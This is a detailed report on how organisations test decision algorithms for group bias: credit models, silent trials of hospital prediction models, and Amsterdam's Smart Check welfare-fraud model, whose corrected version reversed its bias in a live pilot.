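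BISG starts with the racial make-up of people who share the applicant's surname, taken from the census, and adjusts it for where the applicant lives. Suppose half the people with the applicant's surname are Black and half are White, and the applicant's neighbourhood is home to one in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and one in 40,000 of its White residents. Multiplying the surname share by the neighbourhood share gives 0.00005 for Black and 0.0000125 for White. The first is four times the second, so the estimate is 80% Black and 20% White. The tester can give this applicant a weight of 0.8 in the Black group and 0.2 in the White group, or assign applicants to a group when their estimated probability of belonging to it is above some cutoff. The calculation assumes that, within each racial group, surname is unrelated to where people live.

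Errors in estimating applicants' race can hide a gap in approval rates. Suppose a lender approves 60% of Black applicants and 80% of White ones, a selection ratio of 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. If one in five people in each estimated group belongs to the other, the approval rates appear to be 64% and 76%, and the model passes with a ratio of 0.84. Errors can also exaggerate a gap. BISG identifies Black people more accurately when they live in mostly Black neighbourhoods, and if those neighbourhoods are poorer, the estimated group will look less creditworthy than Black applicants as a whole.

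Hospitals and registries sometimes have the same problem. *Classifying Tumor Reportability Status From Unstructured Electronic Pathology Reports Using Language Models* describes work at a cancer registry that did not record ethnicity, so researchers there used software to estimate it from patients' first and last names. They could test fairness only on the 11,576 records for which the software gave an answer.

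Black and colleagues point out that having an accepted way to estimate applicants' characteristics gives lenders a reason not to ask about them. Relying on estimates also leaves out characteristics such as disability, for which no such method exists. An engineer said that firms mostly tested for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

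When a test finds a gap between groups, many lenders look for a "less discriminatory algorithm", a model that predicts about as well with a smaller gap. Most of the people interviewed relied on a method called drop-one. The lender removes one input, retrains the model, measures the gap and the performance, then puts the input back and tries the next.

Drop-one worked acceptably for small models with a few distinct inputs. In a large model, inputs overlap. If an applicant's postcode and bank branch carry nearly the same information, removing either one changes little because the other still supplies it. The lender would have to remove both, but drop-one removes only one input at a time. With 50 inputs, that means training 50 models, whereas testing every pair would mean training 1,225. Several people in the study said the method no longer works for complex models, though some of their employers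 still used nothing else.

A few lenders search much more widely. They train thousands of candidate models with different inputs and settings, keep those within 1% or 2% of the best performance, and choose the one with the smallest gap. They use data on race only to compare finished models, and one engineer's legal department accepted that this kept the process far enough from disparate treatment. A lender that does this needs to confirm the result on a second set of records, because the smallest of several thousand measured gaps is partly due to luck and the chosen model's gap will probably be larger on new applicants.

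Lenders usually negotiate how much performance they will give up. One measure of performance is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, or KS. A KS of 0.5 means that at the best cutoff, the share of defaulters scoring below it is 50 percentage points higher than the share of repayers, for example 70% against 20%. One vendor described modellers who had a model with a KS of 0.5 and rejected alternatives at 0.49 and 0.48 as not viable. The vendor objected that lenders may let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it. If lenders accept a loss of that size as a model ages, it is hard to see why they should reject it when it could narrow a racial gap.

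Many lenders also keep the people who build models away from the data on race, so that nobody can be accused of putting race into a model. The separate testing team is often not allowed to share its results. One engineer described modellers who learned only that they had to change the model, not what was wrong with it. As a compromise, one institution gives modellers an automatic tool that shows how large the gap is, but limits how often they can use it. A lawyer there explained that someone who could run it 150 times could work out the demographic information indirectly.

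### What made lenders do it

Most American discrimination law depends on complaints. If an employer's software rejects someone unfairly, the employment regulator is unlikely to act unless that person suspects it and files a complaint. Financial regulators can also examine a bank for discrimination without a complaint. The people Black and colleagues interviewed considered these examinations far more important than lawsuits. A lawyer at one institution said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review".

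Examinations made testing routine, but they did not guarantee that lenders acted on the results. The fair-lending team can only advise, and executives can launch the original model anyway if they think the alternative costs too much. The team then often writes a memo for the regulator describing the model, the tests, any alternatives and why the lender rejected them. One participant, who had worked both as a regulator and as an engineer, saw a big difference between wanting to show effort and wanting to find a better model. The interviews don't show how much discrimination this work prevented.

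They also describe a system that has since changed. By mid-2026 the CFPB had removed liability for disparate impact from its main rule on credit discrimination. Lenders may still face lawsuits over disparate impact, because courts have consistently read the 1974 law as prohibiting it. But most people in the study said they tested because of examinations, which now give lenders much less reason to test.

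### Refused applicants have no repayment record

A lender can run a new model on the files of people it once refused and see whether the model would have approved them, but not whether they would have repaid. This problem, called selective labels, can make a biased model look fair.

In this example, the old process was stricter with group B. The lender does not know the two figures for refused applicants who would have repaid.

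| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved in the past | 800 | 400 |
| Approved and repaid | 720 | 360 |
| Refused in the past | 200 | 600 |
| Refused but would have repaid (unknown) | 100 | 400 |
| New model approves, of those who repaid | 648 of 720 (90%) | 324 of 360 (90%) |
| New model approves, of refused people who would have repaid | 20 of 100 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
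| New model approves, of everyone who would repay | 668 of 820 (81%) | 404 of 760 (53%) |

On the records the lender has, the new model approves 90% of repayers in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity exactly. But among all the people who would repay, it approves 81% in A and 53% in B. The model treats the two groups the same within each half of the records. The gap arises because it learned to approve fewer applicants like those the old process refused, and most of B's good borrowers are like them.

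The lender can calculate how wrong its result might be. The new model approves 120 of the 600 people in B whom the old process refused. If all 120 would have repaid and the other 480 would not, the model approves 92.5% of B's repayers. If none of the 120 would have repaid and the other 480 all would, it approves 39%. The same calculation for A gives a range from 74% to 91%. The records are therefore consistent with both a model that is fair to B and one that turns away most of B's good borrowers. The selection ratio avoids this uncertainty because it can be calculated without knowing who would have repaid.

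To narrow the range, the lender needs outcomes for some of the people it refused. If it lent to a random 60 of B's 600, about 40 would repay and 20 would default, and it would know the group's repayment rate to within about 12 points. The lender would bear the losses from those defaults, and the test would no longer be without effect. Another method is off-policy evaluation, which *AI as an intervention* recommends for medical AI. This method uses past cases in which people happened to decide as the new system would have, and gives more weight to the kinds of cases that are rare among them. It works if two loan officers would have treated the same applicant differently. If the old process refused everyone below a fixed score, there are no past loans below that score to use.

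### How a hospital runs a model silently

Hospitals have less trouble with missing outcomes because they usually learn what happened to each patient, whether or not a model flagged them. More often, their problem is that a model works on tidy past records but fails on the ward. The Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial tool that warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, was in use at hundreds of American hospitals before anyone evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a later evaluation across 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. The doctors and nurses had not noticed, because they saw the alerts one patient at a time.

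A silent run can reveal such failures before anyone relies on the model. In *P-WIN deployment*, Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) describe a silent run in the intensive care unit of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Their model predicts four kinds of emergency, including cardiac arrest and the sudden need for a breathing tube. Every 30 minutes between 7 January and 7 April 2026, a program requested current data on every patient from the hospital's record system. The model calculated each patient's risk from 550 variables, such as medicines and laboratory results. If the risk exceeded a threshold the researchers had fixed in advance, the program stored an alert on a research server, where the staff treating the children could not see it. The program created no further alerts for that child for the next 12 hours.

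The researchers later compared the alerts with what happened. The unit treated 1,005 patients, 62 of whom had a total of 99 emergencies that counted for the study. The model had raised an alert between one and 24 hours before 73% of the emergencies, compared with 39% for the hospital's existing warning tool and 23% for the staff's own lists of high-risk patients. The comparison with the staff is rough because they drew up their lists for the next 12-hour shift and considered a wider range of problems. Only 4% of the model's alerts came between one and 24 hours before an emergency.

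On records from 2021 and 2022, the same model had caught 80%, so the live result was only slightly worse. But during the silent run, requests to the record system sometimes failed, and the program then had to use older values. A test on stored records could not have exposed this fault. The team wants to fix it before any doctor relies on the alerts.

Other systems have done worse in live runs. Rigny, Biggart and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, tested a model that predicts whether a child with heart disease will stay in hospital for more than three days. It was correct for 88% of past cases at London's Great Ormond Street Hospital, but for only 78% of 1,052 live admissions over six months. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports that a system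 that looks for side effects of cancer treatment also did worse in a silent run on 884 clinical notes than on past records. The researchers attribute this to changes in how staff wrote notes and in the mix of patients.

In its first silent run, the infant-kidney model described earlier classified every kidney as obstructed. Giving it each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC by only 0.01. The team then noticed that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs restored most of the lost performance.

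Silent runs are also easier to approve than other trials. A British hospital trust testing chest X-ray software could treat its silent run as an evaluation of its own service, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. Outside medicine, Amsterdam used a silent run for its welfare model.

### What silent trials report about groups

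Tweedy and colleagues compared the share of emergencies that the model caught in different groups of patients.

| Patients | Emergencies caught | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| White | 83% | 72–93% |
| Black | 57% | 33–81% |
| Other races | 69% | 50–85% |
| Boys and men | 72% | 60–83% |
| Girls and women | 73% | 59–88% |
| Private insurance | 76% | 63–87% |
| Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) | 71% | 58–83% |

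None of the differences was statistically significant, but the article is too generous in saying that the model "exhibited fairness across demographic subgroups". The gap between White and Black patients was 26 points, with a p-value of 0.07, which means that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. Only 15 Black patients had an emergency, so the data are consistent with both no difference and a very large one. The article acknowledges that small numbers limit its conclusions. It also compares only the emergencies caught, so it does not show whether one group had more false alarms.

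In the kidney study, the comparison by sex used even fewer cases. *The silent trial* reports that in a second silent run, the corrected model caught 97% of obstructed kidneys in boys and 100% in girls, but only six of the 75 obstructed kidneys in that run were girls'. A model that catches only 61% of girls' obstructed kidneys would still catch all six about one time in 20. The confidence interval for girls nevertheless runs from 100% to 100%, probably because the researchers calculated it by resampling the six results, which were all correct. The study also compared results by ultrasound machine, which directly affects the images, and by postcode, but not by ethnic group.

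Rigny and colleagues break down their results on past records by sex and ethnicity, but report the silent run by month. A model that loses ten points of accuracy on live patients may lose more for some groups than for others, so equal results across groups on past records are weak evidence that it was fair on the ward.

In its summary of the international review mentioned earlier, Adelaide University does not say how many of the 75 silent trials compared groups. It says that some trials used measures of little clinical value and that others reported the bare minimum, omitting how the model performed in a clinical setting. No formal guidelines exist for such trials, though members of the review team are developing some. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, another review from 2026, also finds that methods vary and that nobody has standardised them. *A practical guide to the implementation of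 AI in orthopaedic research* treats a comparison across groups as a core requirement for approval by an American ethics board. If boards enforced this, most new trials would at least report how the groups compared.

### How many cases a comparison needs

Reporting the numbers helps only if there are enough of them. Suppose a system wrongly flags 8% of the people in one group and 5% in another. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists. The number of cases needed in each group is approximately:

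n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.08 and p₂ = 0.05, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1211 / 0.0009, or about 1,060 cases per group. With that many cases, one test in five would still miss the difference.

The tester has to find 1,060 people in each group whom the system should not have flagged, since only they can be wrongly flagged. Detecting a smaller gap takes far more people, about 4,690 in each group to tell 8% from 6.5%.

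Most groups of interest are also minorities. If the group with the 8% rate makes up a tenth of the cases and the tester uses every case, the test needs about 690 people from that group and 6,190 from the other. A service that handles 100 such cases a week would have to run the system silently for 16 months.

The gap in Philadelphia was much larger, 83% against 57%, and detecting it takes about 45 emergencies in each group. If Black patients had about a quarter of the 99 emergencies, in line with their share of the patients who had an emergency, the silent run would have needed to last nearly six months instead of three. Detecting a gap of 10 points would take about 265 emergencies in each group, or more than two and a half years. These estimates are optimistic because one child can have several emergencies, and a model that misses the first may well miss the next.

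Few researchers seem to make this calculation beforehand. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found that only 29 of 131 studies of commercial software that analyses images of the eye had calculated the sample size they needed. A hospital that cannot wait years can pool its results with other hospitals, or first replay the model on several years of past records and use the silent run to check for changes. If neither is possible, it can publish the confidence interval without claiming that the model is fair.

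### When nobody sees the warning

Hiding the output from staff protects patients from a bad model and prevents its predictions from affecting the outcomes used to check them. In *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools*, Nord-Bronzyk, Savulescu and colleagues (2025) explain how a wrong prediction can appear correct once staff see it. If a score wrongly indicates that a patient is almost certain to die, doctors may turn to others they think they can save. If the patient then dies, the record shows a correct prediction, and no later check of accuracy will find the mistake.

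Outcomes in a silent run depend on the care patients receive. If the model raises a hidden alert, and a nurse notices the same signs and prevents the emergency, the alert counts as false although it was right. This can distort a comparison between groups. If staff respond faster to White children than to Black children with the same signs, they will prevent more emergencies among White children, and the model will seem to raise more false alarms about them. A tester who trusted this result might raise the threshold for White children and make the model worse. To find such cases, someone has to read the files of a sample of patients whose alerts were counted as false and check what treatment they received.

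According to *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026), running a model silently can show whether its predictions arrive in time, how much data is missing and which patients it covers. Because nobody reacts to a hidden warning, testing whether the model helps patients requires a separate study that compares care with and without it.

Some of the hidden warnings are correct. In Philadelphia, alerts came between one and 24 hours before eight of the ten cardiac arrests in the study. At least one of these eight had no warning from the existing tool or the staff's lists. A doctor who had seen the alert might have prevented that arrest, or might have ignored the alert, since 24 of every 25 alerts were not followed by an arrest in that window.

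The usual defence of withholding warnings is that nobody knows yet whether they are useful. This argument is strong at the start, because a useless model harms other patients by taking up doctors' attention. A false alarm about one child, for example, can delay care for the next. The argument weakens as results come in. *Protecting Life While Preserving Liberty*, on software that predicts suicide, suggests that once such predictions are reliable, the danger may count as foreseeable, in which case people should act on it. Doctors interviewed for *Physicians' perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice* raised a related problem. Software that reads heart traces can reveal a risk that nobody was looking for, and it is unclear whether doctors must tell the patient, who may not want to know.

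Delaying a useful tool can harm patients even when no single warning stands out. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues discuss a plan to run a triage score silently for six months in Singapore, where the median wait for admission can exceed 28 hours at some hospitals on some days. On past records, the score predicted deaths within 30 days better than the current triage scale did. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues support the silent run but stress that emergency departments already make mistakes, and that a good tool cannot prevent them while it is kept out of use.

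Bias makes it harder to decide whether to switch a model on. If the Philadelphia model really catches 83% of emergencies among White children and 57% among Black children, using it could widen a gap in care. But the existing tool catches only 39% of emergencies among all children, so the new model might still serve Black children better. To find out, the hospital would have to compare both tools on the same Black patients.

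Before the run begins, a hospital can decide how many cases it needs, set dates for people outside the clinical team to review the results, and agree on what result would end the run early. It can also allow clinicians to see the most extreme warnings. Each disclosed warning removes one patient from the clean comparison, but this loss is small if few warnings are disclosed.

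## A welfare-fraud model tested silently and then live: Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), a model to pick out welfare applications that needed a closer look. The city tested it on past investigations, then on almost a year of applications without consequences for the applicants, and in 2023 in a live pilot on incoming applications. The first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch people. The city corrected this, and the corrected model looked fair in its tests. But in the live pilot it wrongly flagged Dutch people more often, and the city stopped the project.

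### What the city built

Amsterdam had good reason to be careful because the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or children of migrants, and resigned over the scandal in 2021. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, the city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find errors in a larger share of those it did investigate, and treat groups more equally than its caseworkers did. In one document, the city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

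The model was an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each feature, uses it to convert the feature's value into points, and adds up the points to get a score. Staff can therefore see how much each feature contributed. The 15 features included an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity.

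The model was trained on data from 3,400 past investigations. The city doesn't choose whom to investigate at random, so these files did not represent ordinary applicants well. More than half were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city admitted to Lighthouse Reports that the label was open to subjective interpretation. The label does not seem to mean that someone had done something wrong, since Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, said that more than half of investigations of applications found no wrongdoing.

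### Equal burdens or equally reliable flags

Needless investigations can be stressful or even traumatic, so the city wanted to spread them evenly and chose the false positive share as its measure of bias. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency. The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because a tester only has to check the people the model flagged and doesn't need to know how many cases it missed.

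Lighthouse Reports published the first model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality. It did not publish the base rates in the table, but they follow from its figures. The model wrongly flagged 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants, which was 43.88% of those who should not have been flagged. The people who should not have been flagged were therefore 17.68 / 43.88, or 40%, of the group, and the other 60% were investigation-worthy. The same division for Dutch applicants gives 47%.

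| First model | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation-worthy (implied base rate) | 60% | 47% |
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Investigation-worthy applications that the model flagged (implied) | 59% | 44% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The model had a much higher false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones, but its false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants.

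As with groups A and B at the start, the unequal base rates make it impossible to fix both gaps. Suppose the model had matched its Dutch rates in both groups, catching 44% of the investigation-worthy applications and wrongly flagging 25.86% of the rest. Out of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it would have flagged 265 correctly and 104 wrongly. That means 28% of its flags on them would have been wrong, compared with 40% for Dutch applicants, so the gap in false discovery rates would have grown from 6 points to 11.

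The city's own measure, the false positive share, would also have been unequal, with 10.4% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones wrongly flagged. Equalising it at 13.7% would still have put non-Dutch people with nothing to investigate at higher risk, because the model would have had to wrongly flag 137 of those 403 people, or 34%, compared with 26% of Dutch people with nothing to investigate.

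This last difference depends on base rates as high as those in the table. If only 5% of one group and 9% of another warrant investigation, nearly everyone in both groups is honest, so the false positive share and the false positive rate are almost the same, but the conflict with the false discovery rate remains.

Lighthouse Reports doesn't say in its methodology which data these figures describe. The training and test data seem more likely, because over half the files there were investigation-worthy, which fits base rates of 47% and 60%. Those rates would be surprisingly high for ordinary applicants. But 17.68% is 29% more than 13.70%, which is close to the 30% difference that Lighthouse Reports gives for the phase without consequences, so the figures could describe that phase instead.

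### The phase without consequences

The city next ran the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Human experts re-examined those the model flagged, and their findings had no effect on the applicants. According to the Pulitzer Center, the analytics team ran the model in May 2022, after all these applications had come in. If so, the test was partly a replay, and it didn't show how the model would perform on data arriving day by day. Unlike most replays, though, it included a fresh human judgement on every application the model flagged.

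The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before replacing them. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction to the model, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Overall, though, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were. The team knew the city would cancel the project unless they could correct this.

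### Reweighting the training data

To remedy the bias, the city gave some training files more weight than others. Among investigation-worthy files, it gave more weight to those of people with a Western nationality and less to those of people with a non-Western nationality. Among the remaining files, it did the opposite.

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, describe the standard way to calculate such weights:

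weight = (group's share of all files × label's share of all files) / share of files with both

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 files, 300 are from non-Western nationals and 700 from Western ones. At the table's base rates of 60% and 47%, 180 and 329 of these files are investigation-worthy, or 50.9% of the total. An investigation-worthy file gets a weight of 0.3 × 0.509 / 0.18, or 0.85, if it is from a non-Western national, and 1.08 if it is from a Western one. The weights for files that are not investigation-worthy are 1.23 and 0.93, respectively. After weighting, both groups are 50.9% investigation-worthy, so the model is less likely to raise a score because of a feature that is only correlated with nationality.

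The published accounts don't give Amsterdam's formula, but its weights went in the same directions. This formula pushes the model towards flagging both groups at the same rate. The city had a different goal, an equal share of wrong flags, and a model can get closer to one goal without reaching the other.

If the groups differed because caseworkers had too readily labelled non-Western nationals as investigation-worthy, the weights correct some of that bias, but they introduce a bias into the model if the labels were right. Amsterdam had only its investigators' labels, so it could not tell which was true.

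Ionescu and colleagues simulated the second possibility, in which the labels are accurate and the groups really differ. In one set of simulations, a minority made up a fifth of the population, and 13.5% of its members had the condition the model was meant to detect, compared with 10% of everyone else. Reweighting narrowed the gap between the groups' shares of missed cases, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority, around 82 more for every 10,000 members. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and the result was similar for six types of model.

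In medicine, a missed case may leave a patient untreated. In Amsterdam, being flagged burdens the applicant, so lower scores help the minority, while other people are harmed when their scores go up. A Western national could cross the threshold of 0.56 even though nothing in the application had changed.

The remedy worked in the city's tests. Western and non-Western nationals had almost the same false positive share, and the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants disappeared. The model also seemed better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved scrutiny, with a 20% improvement in accuracy. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, took the fairness result as permission to continue. In its entry for *Researchworthiness* in the government's Algorithm Register, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

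Other gaps remained or grew after the reweighting. The difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened substantially. Men still had more wrong flags than women. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and it rose further. The city had not looked at parents, and only the journalists' tests revealed this gap.

Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the case when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed. Parents did worse because the city had corrected for nationality alone, not because the mathematics required it.

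Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned officials in a letter that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. The data the city shared with Lighthouse Reports used broad groups based on sex, age, parenthood and citizenship, so a Dutch citizen with Moroccan parents counted simply as Dutch.

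### No silent run of the corrected model

No published account describes a silent run of the reweighted model on new applications. The city gave Lighthouse Reports the model's results on three datasets, including the applications from 2021 and 2022, both before and after reweighting. It therefore appears to have tested the reweighted model on old applications and then gone straight to a live pilot.

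This matters because the experts had re-examined the applications that the first model flagged, and the reweighted model would have flagged some different people, including Western nationals whose scores had risen. Unless experts re-examined their applications too, the city had only the caseworkers' original decisions to go by for the people whom the reweighting affected most. The applications were also more than a year old when the pilot began.

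### The live pilot

Sources differ on when the pilot ran. Lighthouse Reports puts it between June and August 2023, the Algorithm Register between April and July, and an account on the city's research site between April and August. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications.

According to the register entry, when the model flagged an application, an enforcement employee checked whether it was worth investigating. If it was, a second employee investigated and a third, from the income department, made the final decision. Unflagged applications went to the income department, whose staff could still ask for an investigation. The city wrote instructions and trained employees so that they would not trust the model too readily.

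The model flagged more people than the city had intended, and its bias had changed direction. According to Lighthouse Reports, its flags were about as likely to be right as the caseworkers' had been.

| Who was wrongly flagged more often | By sex | By nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women | Dutch |
| First model, phase without consequences | Men, by 14% | Non-Dutch, by 30% |
| Reweighted model, tests before the pilot | Men | Almost no difference |
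| Reweighted model, live pilot | Women, by 22% | Dutch |

The city's own evaluation was more favourable. *Slimme Check* (Goelzer, 2024), on the city's research site Openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The reported drop in false positives is hard to reconcile with the journalists' findings. If the city carried out more investigations and the same share were justified, the number of unjustified ones must have gone up.

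The two sides may have compared the pilot with different periods. The Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening. The register entry supports Lighthouse Reports, because it describes employees checking applications the model had already flagged rather than screening all applications independently. The city therefore had no caseworkers' results from the same weeks to compare with the model's. It could have obtained them by keeping the old screening for a random half of the applications.

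### Why the test result did not carry over

The model flagged too many applications because about half of the files it learned from were worth investigating, and its scores reflect that share. In such data, a score of 0.56 means a 56% chance that an application deserves investigation. If the true share among ordinary applicants is 7%, and the applications otherwise resemble the training files, the same score means a chance of only about 9%. For a real chance of 56%, the threshold would have had to be about 0.94. These figures are rough because the 7% is only the share that caseworkers flagged, but they are consistent with Lighthouse Reports' view that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

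The low threshold may have widened an existing gap, but it doesn't by itself explain why Dutch applicants now fared worse, since it applied to everyone. Reweighting had raised some Western nationals' scores, and if many of them ended up just above 0.56, a higher threshold would have kept them from being flagged. The city could have checked this by recalculating the gaps at several thresholds with the scores it already had, but no published account reports such a test.

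Overcorrection could explain the reversal by nationality. The city chose its weights to offset a difference between groups in the training files. If the groups differed less among ordinary applicants in 2023, the same weights would have overcorrected and shifted the extra flags to Dutch people, as happened. But the replay on applications from 2021 and 2022 suggested the weights were about right, so either the applicants had changed since then or that test was misleading. The published accounts don't compare applicants from the two periods.

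Overcorrection explains the reversal by sex much less well, because the city had not tried to correct for sex. That reversal could be due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, a difference of about 22%. The margin of error would range from women being 8% less likely than men to be wrongly flagged to 61% more likely. For a 22% difference to be statistically significant, the model would have had to wrongly flag about 18% of all men, more than twice the share of people whom caseworkers used to flag for any reason. The city also compared several pairs of groups, so a single chance gap would not be surprising.

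Lighthouse Reports calls the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the pilot substantial, and chance may be a weaker explanation for it. Still, the city reasonably described its bias analysis as inconclusive, given the size of the pilot.

A less obvious possibility is that the change came from the people judging the flags. A flag counts as wrong when an investigator decides that the application did not deserve one. In the earlier phase, experts made that decision knowing it would have no consequences. In the pilot, enforcement employees made it about live cases. If they dismissed flags on women and Dutch people more readily, the model would seem to flag those groups wrongly more often, even if the model itself had not changed. The caseworkers' flags showed the same pattern, which fits this explanation, since enforcement staff presumably judged those too. The city could have tested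 this by giving the same files to several investigators, with names and nationalities removed from some copies.

Missing outcomes for unflagged people cannot have caused the reversal, because the city's chosen measure doesn't use those outcomes. The missing data does make the false positive rates uncertain.

The published evidence isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right, but it does give reason to criticize the order of the city's tests. The pilot revealed the bias by counting wrong flags, which the city had already done in 2022 without consequences for anyone. If the city had run the reweighted model silently on applications from early 2023 and had experts re-examine the flagged ones, it would probably have seen the excess of flags before it led to any applicant being investigated. It would also have seen the reversal, unless that came from how employees behaved in live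 cases.

### How far the journalists' figures can be trusted

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls the model "both biased and ineffective". European privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual applicants' data, so the journalists wrote their own tests, and city staff ran them and returned only totals. This meant the city could have supplied wrong or invented numbers, but Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that it had, and the results largely agree with the city's internal reports.

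The city also could not reproduce all of its own work. It could not recreate the split of files into training and test data. Its new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, although they led to the same conclusions. The split can strongly affect measured bias, which is a reason not to put much weight on small differences between the model's versions, and a reason for developers to save the exact split along with the model.

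### The decision to stop

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the pilot. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, he did so because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The council agreed the following April. The city estimated that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

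De Koning accepted that the team could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, but wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. This was reasonable statistically, because the threshold was easy to change and a longer trial would have shown whether the reversal was real. But a longer live trial would also have exposed more applicants to a model that had not been shown to be any better than the caseworkers, whereas another silent run would not have.

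In March 2022, long before there were any results, the Participation Council told the city to stop the project. The council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, considered the use of birth year discriminatory. It also thought processing everyone's data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables but continued the project, which its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and Deloitte had all approved.

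In early November 2023, De Zwart recommended ending it. He argued that the city had not shown enough need for the model to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment, and he doubted that any technical correction could remove that risk. A better result in the pilot would not have answered his objection or the Participation Council's. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, thought the city's many protocols had hidden political questions, such as what kind of profiling is justified. The city council had heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

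Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, was uneasy about ending the pilot because it meant returning to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people should hold an algorithm to a higher standard than the staff it replaces, when nobody had systematically tried to correct the staff's bias. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said the council had always called the old process discriminatory.

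In 2024 Groot Wassink announced a trial that could help measure that bias. The City of Amsterdam's letter to the council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, explains that enforcement staff would keep checking people when something looked suspicious, but would also check some people at random. The random checks would show how often errors occur among people nobody suspected, which the city could not learn from the training files or the pilot.

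## What regulators' sandboxes have reported about bias

Regulators' sandboxes have published far less than Amsterdam, which gave journalists enough figures on Smart Check to work out its error rates by nationality. The sandboxes' reports are best read like doctors' case reports on single patients, which can draw attention to a problem nobody had thought of but can't show how common it is.

*From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation* (Paul and Åm, 2025) calls the AI sandbox of Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, the most comprehensive in Europe so far. The authority publishes a report on each project, and its web page *Reports from the sandbox projects* lists 17. Two deal with discrimination, one on a welfare agency's model and one on a hospital's. The other 15 are mainly about privacy and data sharing.

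### A Norwegian model that predicts the length of sick leave

NAV, the Norwegian labour and welfare agency, must arrange a meeting with anyone whose sick leave is about to pass 26 weeks, along with their employer and doctor, unless the meeting is obviously unnecessary. Its advisers decide in week 17 whether to call the meeting, so they have to predict who will be back at work nine weeks later. NAV suspected that its advisers called too many meetings, and built a model to predict how long each absence would last. It trained the model on the records of people previously on sick leave, including diagnoses, earlier absences and free-text notes on sick-leave certificates. In an early design, advisers would see three factors that pointed to a longer absence and three that pointed to a shorter one.

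The tool was almost ready for use when NAV joined the sandbox, according to Datatilsynet's *Sluttrapport fra sandkasseprosjektet med NAV* (2022), the project's final report. NAV had already developed ways to compare the model's results by sex, age, diagnosis and other characteristics. Sandbox participants discussed whether these were the right comparisons, with help from Norway's Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud. The report's chapter on fairness describes the method but gives no results for any group.

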